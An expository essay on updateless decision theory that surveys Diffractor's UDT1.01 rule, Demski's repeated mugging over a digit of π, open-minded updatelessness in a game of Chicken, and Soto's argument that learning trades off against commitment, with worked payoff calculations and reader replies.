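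However, the agent can't use its latest information about whether those other effects exist. Suppose that before the toss it believes being a payer raises its chance of the prize by 90 percentage points. After seeing tails, it studies Omega's records and learns that Omega guesses at random. If it follows the rule literally, it still values the effect on heads at 1/2 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 4,500, against a cost of 1/2 × 100 = 50, so it still pays. If it had read the records just before the toss, it would have kept its money. Defenders of the rule can compare this to a promise, which may bind someone even after the reasons for making it turn out to be false. But the promise has limits, because the agent judges the cost of paying by its current beliefs. If it learns after the toss that it needs the $100 for medicine worth $20,000 to it, the cost rises to 1/2 × 20,000 = 10,000 and it refuses.

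How often such past commitments outweigh present concerns depends on how much influence the agent's later choices have. Let m(s) be how much switching the agent's action in situation s changes the probability of an early event, such as someone rescuing the agent, and let μ(s) be the probability of reaching s. As a rough test, Diffractor says the early event controls the choice if m(s) is greater than μ(s), and the agent's present circumstances control it otherwise.

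Assume that each switch changes the probability of the early event by a fixed amount, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The influences m(s) then can't add up to more than 1, because switching every action in the favourable direction would change the probability by their sum. The early event controls a choice only in situations where m(s) > μ(s), so the expected number of such choices is the sum of μ(s) over those situations. This is less than the sum of m(s) over the same situations, so it can't exceed 1. As far as that event is concerned, a long-lived agent should expect to update fully almost all the time.

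The assumption of fixed amounts excludes a world that rewards one exact policy and punishes every deviation. In such a world, each choice could be decisive. The result also holds only on average, so an agent may keep deferring to its early beliefs if its life takes a course it thought very improbable.

Deferring to a past self is useful only if that self doesn't have to understand every connection between branches. With ten days of signals, describing how each situation affects every other would take around four million numbers. In Diffractor's approach, the past self only estimates how much each action in each situation adds to its overall expected utility, which takes a few thousand numbers. Similarly, a person can believe that keeping secrets is a useful habit without knowing on which occasions it will help.

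Diffractor reports a proof that, whenever the agent could have planned its response, using UDT1.01 slightly more often helps at least as much as using any rival method slightly more often. But the proof needs assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong, and an attempt to run the rule on a logical inductor failed. Diffractor promised the full algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but the series index lists only five.

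### Repeated mugging over a digit of π

The bound of one applies to each early event separately, so it doesn't stop an agent from deferring to the same past self forever. In Demski's repeated mugging, Omega comes back every week and asks for $100 based on the same coin flip. Each payment affects a different event, that week's prize in the heads branch. The latest self that didn't know how the coin had landed would have approved every payment, so an agent following the UDT1.01 rule never stops paying.

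Demski suggests replacing the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of π. Omega uses the same digit every week, and an agent that initially gives each value a probability of 1/2 has the same expected payoffs as before. But the agent can calculate the digit and see that the branch it is paying for could never have existed. Demski expects that even people who would happily pay once will feel foolish after paying for a hundred weeks.

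One reader would never pay when the offer depends on a digit of π, because a different digit would conflict with other things the reader knows. Another suggested that an agent that would have worked out the digit by day 1,000 anyway should perhaps stop paying on day 1,001, since it would have refused a first offer made that day. A third thought that agents should keep their original prior about the physical world but learn about logic and mathematics, so they would pay when the offer depends on a coin but not when it depends on a digit.

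Demski suggests that an agent should eventually update on every fact, though not necessarily at once. In the stronger of his two versions, for every state of belief the agent passes through, there is a date after which all its decisions are the best by that state. This includes its original state, so its decisions must eventually be the best by its first prior and by all its later beliefs. That is impossible in the repeated mugging, where paying every week is best by the first prior and never paying is best by the later beliefs. The stronger version therefore works only for a prior that gives too little weight to unending demands of this kind to affect what the agent does. In the weaker version, Eventual Learning, the agent moves its anchor forward and stops paying.

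How much the agent gives up by stopping depends on whether one measures it by the agent's original prior or by its later beliefs. Suppose the agent discounts money by 1 per cent a week. Paying forever is then worth $495,000 by the original prior but costs $10,000 by the later beliefs. If the agent pays for 69 weeks and then stops, it gets about half the gain by the first measure and takes about half the loss by the second. One reader objected that this doesn't reconcile updating with not updating, because in any given week the agent does one or the other. Demski replied that he claimed only that an agent can have some of the benefits of each.

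Demski also sketches a reason for paying some of the time. The two branches bargain over the agent's policy, and a fair bargain maximises the product of the money in each. The agent starts with $500 and Omega will visit five times. Paying k times leaves 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k on heads. The product is 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three, so the agent pays twice. He acknowledges that a tails branch has no motive to enter this bargain, since it gets nothing in return. The example needs a larger agreement that benefits both branches.

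Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with what UDT does in the repeated mugging. He thought the difficulties Demski raises have less to do with learning than with the unsolved philosophical questions of what priors are and what they should contain. Demski conceded that the repeated mugging mostly persuades people who already share his doubts, and put more weight on Lizard World.

cousin_it doubted that UDT has trouble learning in the first place. The agent in the envelope example follows UDT, and it makes full use of the calculation. Demski responded with an agent that will find out whether it ought to value rainbows or puppies, and at first gives each a probability of 1/2. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are, because they are harder to make. Demski then supposes that each set of values also applies to what the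 agent would do in the other world. He calls these hypotheses nosy neighbours.

| Policy | Values apply only to their own world | Values apply equally to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever isn't valuable | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, UDT responds to the evidence as a fully updating agent would. In the last column, it makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. cousin_it questioned whether such hypotheses make sense. Demski allowed that they might not, but said that broad priors contain a lot of nonsense, which an agent may be able to remove only by learning.

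### Revising the prior when a new possibility occurs to the agent

Dai's reply suggests that an agent in this position should correct its prior, which is different from conditioning on an observation. Macé and colleagues develop a version of this for agents that have never conceived of a hypothesis, rather than being unsure whether it is true. Such an agent's prior assigns the hypothesis no probability, so conditioning can't introduce it.

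In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her entire policy, moves first, and chooses his best response to it. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, he swerves and she gets 0. She therefore commits to daring, but then sees him dare anyway. It occurs to her only then that he might be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever he predicts.

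A closed-minded agent would ignore the new idea and carry out its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of crazy drivers. It then switches to the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. If the revised prior gives probability p to a crazy driver, the policy of daring in response to a dare is worth −10p. The policy of swerving is worth −1, because both kinds of driver dare against it. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10.

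| Revised prior for a crazy driver | Policy of daring | Policy of swerving | Open-minded choice | Choice after a full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Dare | Swerve |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | Swerve | Swerve |

Open-mindedness and a full update lead to different choices in the first row. A normal driver would have foreseen Alice's daring and swerved, so if she holds to that policy, the driver in front of her must be crazy. She still dares and crashes, because the same disposition would have benefited her in the other 95 per cent of cases. A UDT agent pays Omega on tails for the same kind of reason. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page likewise describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without a full update on evidence.

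A normal driver can exploit an open-minded Alice. Suppose he knows that she will assign a probability of 0.50 to the other driver being crazy once the idea occurs to her. He dares in order to give her the idea, and she swerves and gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a rule under which an agent keeps its old plan whenever revising the plan would let others exploit it in this way. The normal driver can't exploit such an agent, but it crashes into the crazy driver, and its policy is worth −5 by its own revised prior. They therefore prefer the open-minded agent, even though it can be exploited.

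Macé and colleagues leave open where the revised prior should come from. If Alice treats the two kinds of driver as equally likely because she can't tell them apart, she gives each 1/2 and swerves. If she considers how drivers come to behave as they do, she might arrive at 0.05 and dare. A popular principle called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the old probabilities constant, so hypotheses at 60 and 40 per cent would fall to 30 and 20 if a new one received half. But it doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis receives, and its critics point out that a discovery may also be evidence about the old hypotheses. Unless Alice has principles for setting priors that don't depend on which answer she wants, she can justify swerving by choosing any number above 1/10, so her revised prior faces the same danger of triviality as a movable anchor.

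An open-minded agent might also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: staying open-minded may take more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others may respond better to an agent with a fixed plan, for instance because they can simulate it more easily. Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, so any of these reasons would count against open-mindedness as a complete theory.

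### The trade between learning and commitment

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto claims that all such schemes face the same tradeoff. Letting a fact affect its choices helps an agent act better in situations where the fact is useful, but makes it less able to coordinate with its counterparts in branches where the fact is different, and gives others more power over what it does. For any one fact and decision, the agent can't get the full benefits of both using the fact and ignoring it.

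Soto argues that if an agent learned everything and then decided which facts to use, that decision would itself depend on what it had learned, unless it ignored the information altogether. This matters when agents interact, as in the game of Chicken. If Alice will swerve whenever she learns that the other driver is going to dare, he has a reason to dare. She may therefore commit to daring before she thinks about him, in case she discovers something that would make her swerve. If he reasons the same way, they crash.

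Soto makes an exception for facts whose uses the agent can foresee. Suppose the agent is sure that it would use a certain digit of π only to answer a quiz show question. It could commit to calculating the digit on the show, answering, and immediately forgetting the digit, and so remain able to bargain with Omega over it. The trade-off is therefore hardest to avoid for unplanned observations, because an agent can restrict the use of a fact in advance only if it knows what the fact might be and where it might matter.

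On this view, Diffractor and Macé et al. strike the balance differently. Soto notes that Diffractor's results assume that few facts harm the agent when it learns them. He sees open-minded updatelessness as a search for partial commitments that look good given current knowledge of game theory. A defender of open-mindedness replied that an agent's revised prior will already account for any specific reason it knows why an open mind would hurt it, and that without such a reason the agent has no grounds for assuming that the harms outweigh the benefits.

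Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because for them learning just means reacting to news in the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that an agent should be updateless if it only wants to maximise expected value according to a given prior. But he replied that in complex environments such agents probably do worse on average, because they stay stuck with mistaken priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

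Yudkowsky's answer works well for plannable observations, because the past self had definite wishes about them. A past self that never imagined crazy drivers had no wish about them, except perhaps a general one that its successor should use its own judgement. If it did wish that, an agent that updates fully on the discovery is following UDT. Whether it would have wished that depends on the conditions for deciding later, which are that it trusted its successor's estimates and that nobody would have responded better to a visible commitment. Alice can meet the first condition easily enough, but the second may fail because other drivers may be watching for a commitment.
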